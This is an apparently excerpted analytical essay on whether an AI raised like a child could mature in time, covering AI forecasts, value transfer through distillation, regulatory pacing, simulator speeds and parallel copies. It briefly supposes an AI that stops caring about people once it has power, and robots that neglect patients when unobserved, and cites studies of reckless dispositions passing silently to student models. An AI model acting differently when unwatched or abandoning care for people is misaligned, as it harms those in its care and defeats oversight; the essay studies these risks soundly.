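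How much this matters depends on when the faults appear. A designer could notice within a few years that an agent has no interest in other people's distress. It would be much harder to notice that the agent will stop caring about people once it has power over them, because a child has no such power. Minai similarly warns that deeply rooted values can give way under stress. The part of the experiment that reveals the most about safety comes at the end, which is a serious weakness in a method whose main selling point is safety.

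### A childhood set against the forecasts

A twenty-year childhood that began in December 2026 would end in December 2046. Many forecasters expect AI to match human experts long before then.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. The raised agent would then be three or four years old. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect even faster progress. They think AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

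The project would be too slow even under more cautious forecasts. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed about whether AI could improve itself very quickly by making better use of a fixed supply of chips. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it could, and he puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, when the agent would be thirteen or fourteen.

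Erdil's median of 2040 leaves a 50% chance that full automation comes later, and presumably some chance that it comes after 2046. So on his view, an agent raised from today could still grow up in time, but only if automation came at least six years after his median. Starting today is also optimistic, because researchers would first have to discover the brain-like algorithm and turn it into working software.

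These forecasts aren't independent, and they change quickly. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than anything else. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now believe it is. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the new predictions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says that a plan should not depend on the crucial events happening that soon. The forecasts are too uncertain to provide a precise date, but an AI with a twenty-year childhood could compete only if most of them are too early by more than a decade.

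Rivals might also acquire some of the abilities that are supposed to make a raised agent special. Kokotajlo expects that once AI automates AI research, AI systems will fairly quickly stop needing huge amounts of data and will learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. Even Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, when an agent that began its childhood now would be one year old, AI will control robots that can fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at about human speed.

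A shorter childhood would be more likely to finish in time. An agent that started now and needed twenty years of experience would have to live at about 1.4 times real speed to finish by Erdil's median date, and at five times real speed to finish in four years, by the end of 2030, the year Patel gives.

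## When would being slower not matter?

A twenty-year childhood could still be worth starting if the delay were harmless. Developers might keep the agent's design up to date while it grows. Their rivals might need an upbringing too, or governments might slow everyone down. Some buyers might also prefer a carefully raised machine to a cleverer one released years earlier.

### Upgrading the agent as it grows

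Most of the penalty for a long training run comes from being stuck with an old algorithm. OpenAI faced a small version of this problem with OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run that lasted ten months and ended soon after the system beat the world champions. During the run, the team repeatedly changed the network and the training method, and the publisher kept updating the game. Starting again after each change would have taken too long, so the team modified the agent they had, a process they called surgery.

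The new network should behave exactly as the old one did. If π is the old policy, meaning the rule that turns an observation into probabilities for each action, and π′ is the new one, then

π′(o) = π(o) for every observation o

Engineers can sometimes achieve this exactly. A new input, for example, makes no difference at first if all its connection weights start at zero. Other changes allowed only an approximate match. The team carried out more than twenty of these operations, about one every two weeks, and many other attempts failed. One successful operation moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match.

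OpenAI then trained a second agent from scratch, using the final design throughout. Berner and colleagues say this took two months, although the dates they give are only 25 days apart. The new agent used about a fifth of the computing and won over 98% of its games against the upgraded agent. Surgery had kept the project going, but the agent it produced had levelled off at a lower skill.

A raised agent's developers might accept that loss, because starting over would take another twenty years. But OpenAI could measure the loss from its upgrades by having the two agents play each other, and no comparable test shows whether an upgraded ten-year-old agent cares about people as much as it did before. The equation also applies only at the moment of the upgrade, and the agent may develop differently once a new algorithm takes over its learning.

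### Do values survive a move to a new design?

Surgery works when the old and new networks have similar parts. If they don't, developers can use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an old one (the teacher). The student can learn from text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. For a raised agent, the teacher would be the half-grown agent in its old design.

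Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a teacher's disposition passes to its students along with its skills. They made two versions of a language model, Qwen3-32B: a cautious one and a reckless one that was more willing to accept harm to people. In a test where a model has to choose between its work target and someone's safety, the cautious version avoided harm 56% of the time and the reckless one 25%. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and smaller models each trained on one version's correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the reckless one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52% and 28%.

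The students therefore reproduced about 88% and 75% of the difference between their teachers, a lot for training data that had nothing to do with safety. But the effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers from the Mistral family, and it almost disappeared in Granite. They did not find out why. In tests of whether the students would refuse harmful requests, neither family of teachers had a consistent effect.

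A larger change in design seems to make transfer harder. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small models a preference for a particular animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained other models on the lists. When student and teacher were the same model, the student's preference was stronger than every control model's in 97% of runs, typically by 35 percentage points. When the student had a different architecture, this happened in 14% of runs, and the typical gain was 2.5 points. Lists of numbers are a harsh test, since a developer moving a raised agent to a new model would use conversations full of the agent's values. On-policy distillation also transferred preferences more consistently.

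Some values may be harder to transfer than others. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) explain that a student can match its teacher's accuracy and still be less truthful or ethical, partly because the training data contain few examples of rare behaviour. For a raised agent, that rare behaviour includes how it would treat people if it had power over them. Their method can repair some of the damage in small models, but it needs pairs of good and bad answers. The designers of a raised agent would not know its values in enough detail to be sure of writing the right pairs. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also reports uneven results. Models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked personal information 5% of the time in one privacy test, compared with 22% for ordinary instruction-trained models, but they gave stereotyped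 answers about twice as often.

The agent could also lose its memories. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports that the standard method passes on skills but not facts, because of the formula it uses to measure the gap between student and teacher. Facts do transfer with a different formula. A developer who used the standard one might produce an agent that has the right habits but doesn't remember who raised it.

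Losses could also build up over several moves. If developers moved an agent to a new design every four years, it would move four times before it was twenty. If it kept 88% of a disposition in each move, it would have 60% left after the fourth, and if it kept 75%, it would have 32% left. These figures are only an illustration. Carers could make up for some of the loss between moves, but only if they noticed it.

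I think upgrading is worth developing, because a twenty-year-old design would be a serious handicap. But upgrading would not make the agent grow up any sooner, so it can't help if rivals have already decided the outcome of the competition by the time the agent matures.

### If rivals have to raise their AIs too

The comparison with pretraining matters less if pretraining cannot produce the most powerful AI, and Byrnes believes it can't. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He thinks people can do this mostly because of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as running a more or less uniform learning algorithm. He expects researchers to build AI on the same principles, probably within 5 to 25 years.

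If he is right, every serious developer will start with a blank learner that needs experience, and the careful ones will be behind only by the extra time that care takes. Byrnes has suggested that fast chips might give a brain-like agent twenty years of experience in a week, unless it also needs thousands of hours with live people. At fourteen hours a day, 5,000 hours with people would take almost a year, so a rival who skipped them would finish about a year earlier, a much smaller lead than twenty years.

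A year might be enough to lose the race. Byrnes guesses that once brain-like AI does anything impressive, researchers will need at most about 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. A team of thirty could do that in a year, while the careful team was still raising its agent. He also expects training to need only about one gaming GPU, so tens of thousands of groups could do it. Some of them would surely skip the upbringing. Others might install more selfish drives, since Byrnes expects competition to favour ruthless agents over generous ones.

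Progress in pretrained models has also made the premise harder to rely on. Byrnes compared the search for the brain's algorithm to a famous math problem that had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. AI has since solved another famous problem, Navier-Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, cites this as a possible example of AI advancing too quickly. Byrnes could fairly reply that proving a theorem is very different from running a company for years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Dario Amodei also says that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human help, though he thinks they may be able to soon.

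So language models may still lack something that brains have. But a developer planning a twenty-year upbringing needs that to stay true until the agent grows up, and needs language models not to discover the brain's algorithm in the meantime. Byrnes doubts that they will discover it on their own, and says he isn't sure it would matter to his argument if they did. It would matter a great deal to the developer, because the agent might still be a small child at that point.

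### If everyone slows down

Many people who build AI would like the option of going more slowly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't propose a particular delay. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

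His November proposals are more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law for the leading AI companies and again rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under the law, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

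| Delay | Length | Share of a twenty-year childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | at least 6 weeks | 0.6% |
| Waiting period in Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Extra time Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years | 5% to 10% |

The waiting periods would recur with each new generation of models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the dangerous stretch lasts six more generations. Six 14-day waits add up to twelve weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The law would have to delay 81 generations in a row to hold rivals back for twenty years with 90-day waits.

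According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that waited even one year by itself could lose its whole lead.

Another part of the November plan might help a raised agent more. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants regulators to block models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. Such a block would have no fixed length, so it could hold pretrained models back until their makers showed that they were safe. But the raised agent would face the same rule, and its developers would need to convince the regulator that a good childhood makes an AI safe. Companies would also use the extra time to make pretrained models safer, and if they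 succeeded, there would be less reason to raise an AI.

The political prospects are mixed. Alberto recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September call, while Donald Trump rejected it and Xi Jinping called it a Cold War playbook. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* is more hopeful about the Congress elected in November 2026. It says an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to proceed. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, which it says would be hard at today's level of concern.

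A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If other countries did the same and everyone obeyed, developers could take as long as they liked to raise an AI. They would have to stop at roughly human ability, but that limit suits raising an AI like a child better than it suits most other methods. This is the only political proposal that would allow as much time as a human childhood takes, and it is also one of the least likely to pass.

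### Selling trust instead of speed

A raised agent might also find buyers who care less about having the first or cleverest machine. Someone choosing a robot to look after a frail parent might value patience and kindness more than mathematical skill. The cost of the upbringing would not be a serious obstacle. Even with the most expensive carers and computing, one childhood would cost about $16 million, or $160 per robot if the developer sold 100,000 of them.

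There is little evidence that people would pay for an AI raised like a child. 80,000 Hours reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. That suggests a preference for caution, but it concerns government policy and doesn't show that families would choose an AI carer raised this way over a cheaper one, or wait for it.

They probably wouldn't have to go without a robot in the meantime. Byrnes expects a generally intelligent AI to work out how to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, as people do, so faster developers could soon offer robots that do household work. Those developers could also earn trust through testing, guarantees and years of service without serious accidents. By the time the first carer raised like a child was ready, a competing robot might have been looking after people for more than a decade. Most families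 would find that record easier to judge than a description of how the new carer was raised.

A care robot raised like a child would have a better chance if robots trained more quickly had performed badly, for instance by neglecting patients when nobody was checking. Buyers might then want a robot that itself cared about its patients. But success in nursing homes would do little to reduce the danger that led people to propose raising an AI like a child, because developers who didn't raise their AIs this way would still build the most powerful systems.

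## How far can a simulated childhood be speeded up?

An agent that lives faster than real time needs a brain that runs faster than a person's and a simulated world that runs equally fast. Both would have to run at about 28 times real speed to fit twenty years of experience into 8.6 months, the best length for a training run according to Epoch AI. Byrnes thinks a thousand times real speed might be possible. Cannell expects a brain-sized agent on graphics chips to run much closer to real time.

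### Fast chips and slow memory

Byrnes's rough estimate is that a simulated childhood could run 1,000 times faster than a real one, so twenty years of experience would take about a week. A 2 GHz chip can switch every half a nanosecond, while he guesses that most operations in a neuron are accurate to about 5 milliseconds, which is ten million times as long. Brains make up for this by having billions of neurons work at the same time, and engineers might be far worse at dividing up the work. Byrnes therefore allows for a 10,000-fold slowdown, which he considers generous, and that leaves the factor of 1,000. He says the real speed-up could be much lower or even higher.

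Cannell objects that running a very large network uses up a chip's speed, and that slow memory access limits the chip further. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he points out that a GPU of 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ operations a second but could fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from memory. To keep such a chip busy, a program has to use each byte it fetches about a thousand times. Programs that train language models get close to this by passing many pieces of text through the same weights together. A single agent processes only one moment of experience at a time, so the chip uses each weight it fetches only once, and most of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

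By a rough calculation, a brain-sized model with 10¹⁴ connections at one byte each would fill about 1,250 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Together the chips could fetch 1.25 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second. If they only had to fetch the connections that were carrying a signal, which Byrnes puts at about 10¹⁴ a second, the agent could run at 12 times real speed. If they had to fetch every connection a hundred times a second to keep up with the timing of neurons, it would run at about an eighth of real speed.

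Adding chips would leave each one with less to read, but the chips would have to exchange results more often. Cannell has said that even a million GPUs would not make one such mind think a thousand times faster. He would rather use the unused arithmetic capacity to run many agents in parallel at about real-time speed.

Byrnes replies that an adult brain probably holds far less information than its number of connections suggests. He puts it at about 10 GB, the amount someone would collect by permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years. A single gaming GPU could read all of that 100 times a second, which he thinks is very likely enough for thinking at human speed. He also notes that people often need a reminder to recall an old memory, which suggests that the brain doesn't use most of its memory during any one thought. If so, a chip would have even less to read.

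But one GPU would only match human speed. To run a thousand times faster, a thousand GPUs would together have to make 100,000 passes through the 10 GB every second. That leaves 10 microseconds for each pass, including the time to exchange results. This might be possible, especially if most of the memory really is dormant, but it would be difficult with a thousand separate chips.

Byrnes's 10 GB is an estimate for an adult mind. A mind that is still learning may need much more memory, because it has to keep track of many ideas that will turn out to be wrong. Byrnes accepts this and guesses that it matters for less than 1% of the signals in the brain. If that guess is too low, Cannell's figures could be the better guide to a simulated childhood, even if Byrnes is right about the adult.

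Cannell doesn't think the limit is permanent. Neuromorphic chips, which keep memory and arithmetic together as the brain does, would largely avoid it, and he has discussed designs that run at 100 times human speed. But he expects the first AGI to run on GPUs before such chips are ready. Even on his view of the hardware, a fivefold speed-up seems plausible, but a thousandfold speed-up needs either a very compact learning algorithm, which nobody has, or a different kind of chip.

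### Thousands of slow worlds

The agent's surroundings may also be hard to speed up. Physics simulators now compute millions of steps a second, but nearly all such figures are totals for many copies of a scene, and the individual copies can be quite slow.

*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators on one gaming GPU. The fastest, Genesis, simulated 131,072 robot arms making random movements at once, computing 11.1 million steps a second in total. Each step covered a hundredth of a second, so Genesis produced about 31 hours of robot movement every second. But each arm moved at only 0.85 times real speed, so twenty years of experience for any one arm would have taken more than 23 years.

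*FALCON-S* (2026) describes a flight simulator with the same pattern. Going from one aircraft on an ordinary processor to 16,384 on a GPU increased the total number of steps per second 33,000-fold, but each aircraft flew only about twice as fast.

Running many copies at once suits robotics researchers, because they mostly want a lot of experience and don't mind which copy it comes from. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025), for example, describes 4,096 copies of a small robot learning in parallel to jump, and reports that simulating robots this way makes training 100 to 1,000 times faster. A childhood in which one agent lives through twenty years in order would have to be speeded up another way.

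Ordinary processors are often better than GPUs at speeding up a single simulation. The documentation for MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, lists a speed of 1.8 million steps a second for a simple humanoid on a 64-core processor. The processor runs 128 simulations side by side, so each one gets about 14,000 steps a second. If a step covers 5 milliseconds of simulated time, as in one of the tasks in *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), each simulation runs at about 70 times real speed. The GPU in the same comparison divides 950,000 steps a second among 8,192 simulations, so each one runs at about 0.6 times real speed.

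A seventyfold speedup would be plenty, but this simulated world contains little more than a jointed figure. The simulator slows down as users add figures, because it has to compute which of them are touching. Simulating a home with furniture, food and working appliances is much slower.

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, used a simulated robot that saw through three cameras and had to do chores ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. After much optimisation, they got six simulators on one GPU to compute a combined 33 steps a second. Real time is 30 steps a second, so each simulator, at 5.5, ran at only 0.18 times real speed. At that speed, twenty years in one of the simulated homes would take 109 years.

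| Simulated world | Copies at once | Speed of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple humanoid, ordinary processor | 128 | about 70 times real speed |
| Simple humanoid, GPU | 8,192 | about 0.6 times |
| Robot arm, GPU | 131,072 | 0.85 times |
| Household with cameras, GPU | 6 | 0.18 times |

The humanoid speeds assume steps of 5 milliseconds. None of these figures is an upper limit, because the researchers were maximizing the total experience from each machine. Using the whole machine to simulate one household would probably do better than 0.18. Getting from there to 28, let alone 1,000, would take much more than tuning.

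The agent can also be slower than the simulator. *FALCON-S* reports that the flight simulation takes less than 10% of training time, and that updating the network limits the speed of training. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, the simulation by contrast takes most of the time in the heavier tasks. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 of their chores to GPT-6 Astra, a language model that controlled the robot by writing short programs, and stopped the simulated clock while the model was computing. It met 64% of the goal conditions on average, compared with 11% for the model they had trained on human demonstrations, but a typical episode took about 17 times as long as it would have in real time.

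### Worlds made of video

A learned world model is a network trained on video that generates each new frame from the earlier frames and the agent's actions, without computing the physics of every object.

The best learned simulators now run in real time. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that generates 60 high-definition frames a second, and *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) reports 40. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a simulator for robot testing that produces 15.3 frames a second. Fifteen frames cover one second of simulated time, so it runs at almost exactly real speed.

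A world model can skip ahead by leaving more time between frames. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RAR*, give its speed relative to real time as

ρ = r / f

where *r* is the number of frames the model generates in a second of wall-clock time, and *f* is the number of frames that make up a second in the generated world. A model that generates 60 frames a second runs at real speed if *f* is 60 and at four times real speed if *f* is 15. Liu and colleagues trained a model to work at several values of *f* and to switch between them without starting again. For the video game *Doom*, the values ranged from 14 to 70, so each frame at the coarsest setting covers five times as much time as one at the finest.

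A lower frame rate loses detail. At 14 frames per simulated second, consecutive frames are 71 milliseconds apart, and the model can miss quick movements between them. Even at that rate, a childhood at a thousand times real speed would need 14,000 frames per real second. World models may get much faster, since most current ones are built for human players, who don't need a world that runs at ten times real speed.

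Keeping a simulated world stable for years may be harder than speeding it up. Each frame builds on the ones before it, so small errors accumulate. Gao and colleagues say that most existing systems stay stable for between a few seconds and a few minutes. Theirs ran for over an hour without visible decay, and *LongForcing* (2026) includes test runs of up to 24 hours. A twenty-year childhood is about 7,300 times as long. Accumulated errors can also affect how objects behave and how the world responds to the agent, so a child might learn something slightly wrong about gravity, for example, even in a world that looks fine.

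### From the simulator to a real room

Skills learned in a simulator are most likely to work in reality when they involve rigid bodies, meaning objects that keep their shape. Four-legged robots that learned to walk in simulation have walked on real ground for years. Their simulators don't need perfect physics, because developers can vary friction and other properties at random during training. A robot that can walk under all those conditions has a good chance of coping with the real ones.

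Collisions are harder to simulate accurately. Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, 16 times in a laboratory and then in each simulator. They paired the simulated cubes with the real ones as favourably as possible and measured the average distance between their final positions. In six of the simulators it was between 2.5 and 5.4 centimetres, which is more than the 2-centimetre width of a cube. In the seventh, Madrona, friction failed to stop the cubes properly, and the average distance was over two metres.

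An error of a few centimetres in a simulation probably wouldn't spoil a child's idea of what happens when a ball hits a stack of blocks, but it would matter to a robot trying to catch one of the blocks. A simulated childhood may therefore be better at teaching general expectations than exact movements, which the agent could practise later in a real body.

Even small changes to the robot can stop practice from carrying over. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra practise each chore before the test, and found that practice with a lighter robot base and different cameras did not transfer to the official robot, although both were simulated. With the correct robot, 8 of 17 first attempts in unfamiliar room layouts succeeded. The team's final entry, which combined the language model with the trained one, fully completed 27.3% of its tasks and came ninth in a 2026 competition. All of these results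 come from simulation, so performance in a real kitchen could well be worse.

Touch is a bigger gap, because nothing in that set-up reported contact or force to the language model, which had to infer from images and finger positions whether the robot was holding something. Young children learn a great deal by handling things, and an agent without touch would miss much of it. Simulating hands that handle objects may at least suit machines that run one agent quickly, since *UniLab* (2026) reports that ordinary processors compare especially well with GPUs in tasks with complex contact and dexterous hands.

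Simulating soft materials takes more computing and adds uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues did not test soft bodies or fluids, and one of the two versions of MuJoCo for GPUs and similar chips doesn't support flexible objects. Some of the heavy workloads in *CRESSim-Neo* simulate materials made of particles. A developer could leave out soft materials and fluids, but then the agent would grow up without baths, blankets or most kinds of food.

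Physics engines don't provide other people, either. A simulated companion with a brain-sized mind would run into the same memory limit as the agent, and accurate physics doesn't help us check whether a simulated mother behaves like a real one. Whether the agent needs a real person depends on how social learning works, but if one is needed, faster hardware soon stops shortening the childhood.

### Live hours set the pace

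Simulation cannot speed up live interaction with people. An agent running at a thousand times real speed would experience a carer's two-second pause as 33 minutes. Its developer would have to slow it to real time for every conversation and speed it up again afterwards. This is the bottleneck that worries Byrnes.

Suppose the agent needs *Y* hours of experience in total, *H* of them are live interaction, and everything else runs at *s* times real speed. Then

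total time = H + (Y − H)/s

Twenty years is about 175,000 hours. If 5,000 of those hours are live interaction and the rest run 1,000 times faster, the live part takes 5,000 hours and the rest takes 170, for a total of 215 days. Live interaction is less than 3% of the agent's life but 97% of the time its developer has to wait.

| Live interaction | Rest at 5x | Rest at 100x | Rest at 1,000x | Rest takes no time |
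|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 73 days | 7 days | 0 |
| 1,000 hours | 4.1 years | 114 days | 49 days | 42 days |
| 5,000 hours | 4.5 years | 279 days | 215 days | 208 days |
| 10,000 hours | 4.9 years | 16 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| 20,000 hours | 5.8 years | 2.5 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |

This makes the dispute between Byrnes and Cannell less important at high speeds. With 5,000 live hours, going from 100 to 1,000 times real speed saves 64 days, and making everything except the live hours instantaneous would save only another week. The dispute still matters a lot at low speeds. If Cannell's limit keeps the agent at five times real speed, the childhood takes more than four years, however few live hours it includes.

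The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much faster a job can get when only part of it is speeded up. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* applies the law to a fictional room where a year passes for every day outside. Programmers could come out after a day with a year's worth of new code, but they would still have to test it with real users at normal speed. Similarly, an agent that needs 5,000 hours with people cannot get through twenty years more than 35 times faster than real time, even on infinitely fast chips.

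A simulated childhood with a speed-up of 1,000 can finish within 8.6 months only if live interaction stays below about 6,100 hours, or a little under an hour a day over eighteen years of experience. This limit assumes that carers work in shifts around the clock. If the agent meets people for only fourteen hours a day and runs at the accelerated speed at night, the limit drops to about 3,700 hours.

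A human child gets far more than that. Three hours of close attention a day adds up to 20,000 hours over an upbringing, which would take 2.3 years to provide even with carers working day and night. Constant adult company adds up to 92,000 hours, which would take 10.5 years. Nobody knows how much of this time affects a child's values, so the number of hours an agent would need is still a guess.

Practice with a real robot adds to the total in the same way, because physical events can't be speeded up. A detailed simulation can be even slower than real time. At the speed of Larchenko and colleagues' household simulators, 1,000 hours of chores would take 227 days, which is longer than 5,000 hours of conversation would take.

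A speed-up would still make it much easier to learn from failed attempts. Three successive attempts would take sixty years at human speed, but only about 21 months if each included 5,000 hours of live interaction and everything else ran at 1,000 times real speed. But a rival whose agents needed no live interaction could run 88 childhoods in that time. That is why Byrnes wants researchers to look for ways to reduce live interaction without losing the prosocial motivations it is supposed to produce.

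## How much time can parallel copies save?

Nobody can speed up an hour-long conversation with a person, but ten copies of an agent could have ten conversations in the same hour. If the developer could then merge what the copies had learned into one set of weights, the agent would gain up to ten hours of conversation in one hour. Copying the agent after it has grown up would be much easier, but would save only money, not time.

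### Copying an adult

A developer has to raise only one agent, because everything it learns is stored in a file that can be copied, while human parents have to start again with every child. Even the most expensive upbringing, at about $16 million, would cost about $16 per agent across a million copies. The developer could also copy the agent at sixteen and train one copy as a nurse and another as an engineer, so each new profession would take a few more years instead of another childhood.

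Copying an adult AI does not shorten the upbringing of the first one. After a twenty-year upbringing, the developer could have a million adults within days, but its rivals would have had twenty years without competition from it. To shorten the upbringing, the developer would have to use copies while it is still under way.

### A hundred lives at once

Cannell expects an AGI to need about twenty years of experience, and thinks parallel copies could compress this about a hundredfold, to 73 days. A hundred to a thousand copies would have different experiences at roughly human speed, all training one shared model. He says deep learning already works this way. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he compares GPT-3's training text to about 5,000 years of human experience, processed in a few months, roughly 10,000 times faster than real time.

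GPT-3 is a weak precedent for raising an AI like a child. All of its text existed before training began, whereas a child's next experience depends partly on what the child has just done. Cannell himself compares GPT-3 to a very old but impaired language area, which is much less than a whole brain. If an agent needed as much experience as GPT-3 did, its childhood would still take fifty years after a hundredfold compression.

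A critic of Cannell's plan raised a related objection about the computing it would need. Cannell wants his agents to grow up in a closed simulation without knowledge of the modern world, so they couldn't read the internet. The critic argued that pretraining is fast only because human civilisation has already produced the data. Agents in a closed world would have to produce their own, which the critic thought would take computing on the scale of simulating a civilisation, and developers would probably need to test many designs. The critic allowed that one large simulation might supply data for all the designs.

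Cannell replied that there is no dataset to recreate, because each agent learns from its own life. Developers would need N trial runs to find a good design anyway. If they did all of these inside the simulation, the precaution would add only one run outside it, for a total of N + 1. This is a good answer if the agent learns as efficiently as a person. But if it needs thousands of years of experience, the critic is right that something has to generate that experience.

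### Ten conversations in an hour

Byrnes imagines making ten copies of an agent with the mind of an eight-year-old. For the next hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. He asks whether a developer could combine what they learned into one model at least as good as one that had done all ten things in turn. In a later version, ten copies each talk to a different person for an hour, and the developer merges the changes to their connections. Byrnes thinks the agent might learn almost as much this way as from ten conversations in a row, especially if the conversations were about different things.

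If he is right, copies would save time that faster chips can't. A single agent needs at least 208 days for 5,000 hours of live interaction, and ten copies would need 21. The carers' total wages would stay the same because they would work the same number of hours in total, but the developer would have to employ ten of them at once.

Byrnes at first assumed the worst case, that a brain's learning algorithm cannot combine parallel experiences at all. Another participant in the discussion objected that animals provide no evidence about this, because they couldn't split and merge even if their learning algorithms allowed it, and compared parallel learning to watching other people run through a deadly maze before having to try it. Byrnes agreed that copies would help, but didn't know whether they could cut thirty years to fifteen, five or two. Some lessons depend on earlier ones. A student has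 to learn multiplication before nonabelian cohomology, a topic in advanced mathematics, so a copy that went straight to the advanced class would learn nothing there.

Suppose a share *q* of the twenty years has to happen in order, and *k* copies divide the rest equally with nothing lost in merging. At human speed,

time = 20 years × (q + (1 − q)/k)

| Share that must happen in order | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
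|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 73 days | 7 days | 0 |
| 1% | 2.2 years | 145 days | 80 days | 73 days |
| 10% | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 25% | 6.5 years | 5.2 years | 5 years | 5 years |

A hundred copies could achieve Cannell's hundredfold saving only if no lesson depended on any other. With a thousand copies, the same saving would be possible even if up to 0.9% of the twenty years, about 66 days, had to happen in order.

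That may be less absurd than it sounds. A pupil who has 150 hours of mathematics a year for twelve years spends 1,800 hours on it, or 75 days without a break. Copies could do many of the other things that fill those twelve years at the same time. Relationships would be harder to divide, because a hundred people who have each known an agent for a month can't give it the experience of knowing someone for eight years. Nobody has measured how much of a childhood has to happen in order, and the table shows that once there are about a hundred copies, that share matters more than the number of copies.

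### The critical batch size

Engineers who train neural networks already face a limit like this. In each training step, the program calculates how every example in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. One example is a poor guide to the best change, so a larger batch gives a better step. But once the average is accurate, more examples hardly improve it, and the next step can't begin until this one has finished.

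McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how quickly the benefit runs out. For a batch of *B* examples, a well-chosen step improves the model by

improvement = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + B_noise/B)

where B_noise, the gradient noise scale, measures how much the examples disagree compared with the strength of what they have in common. When *B* is much smaller than B_noise, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. When it is much larger, doubling the batch achieves almost nothing.

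Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between steps and data:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

*S* is the number of steps the run takes to reach a given level of skill, and *E* is the number of examples it uses. S_min and E_min are the smallest numbers needed to reach that level, although no run can achieve both. The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min, and a run at that batch size takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum examples. If a run comes within 10% of the fewest steps, the first bracket is 0.1, so the second has to be 10. That run needs 11 times the minimum examples, and a run within 1% needs 101 times.

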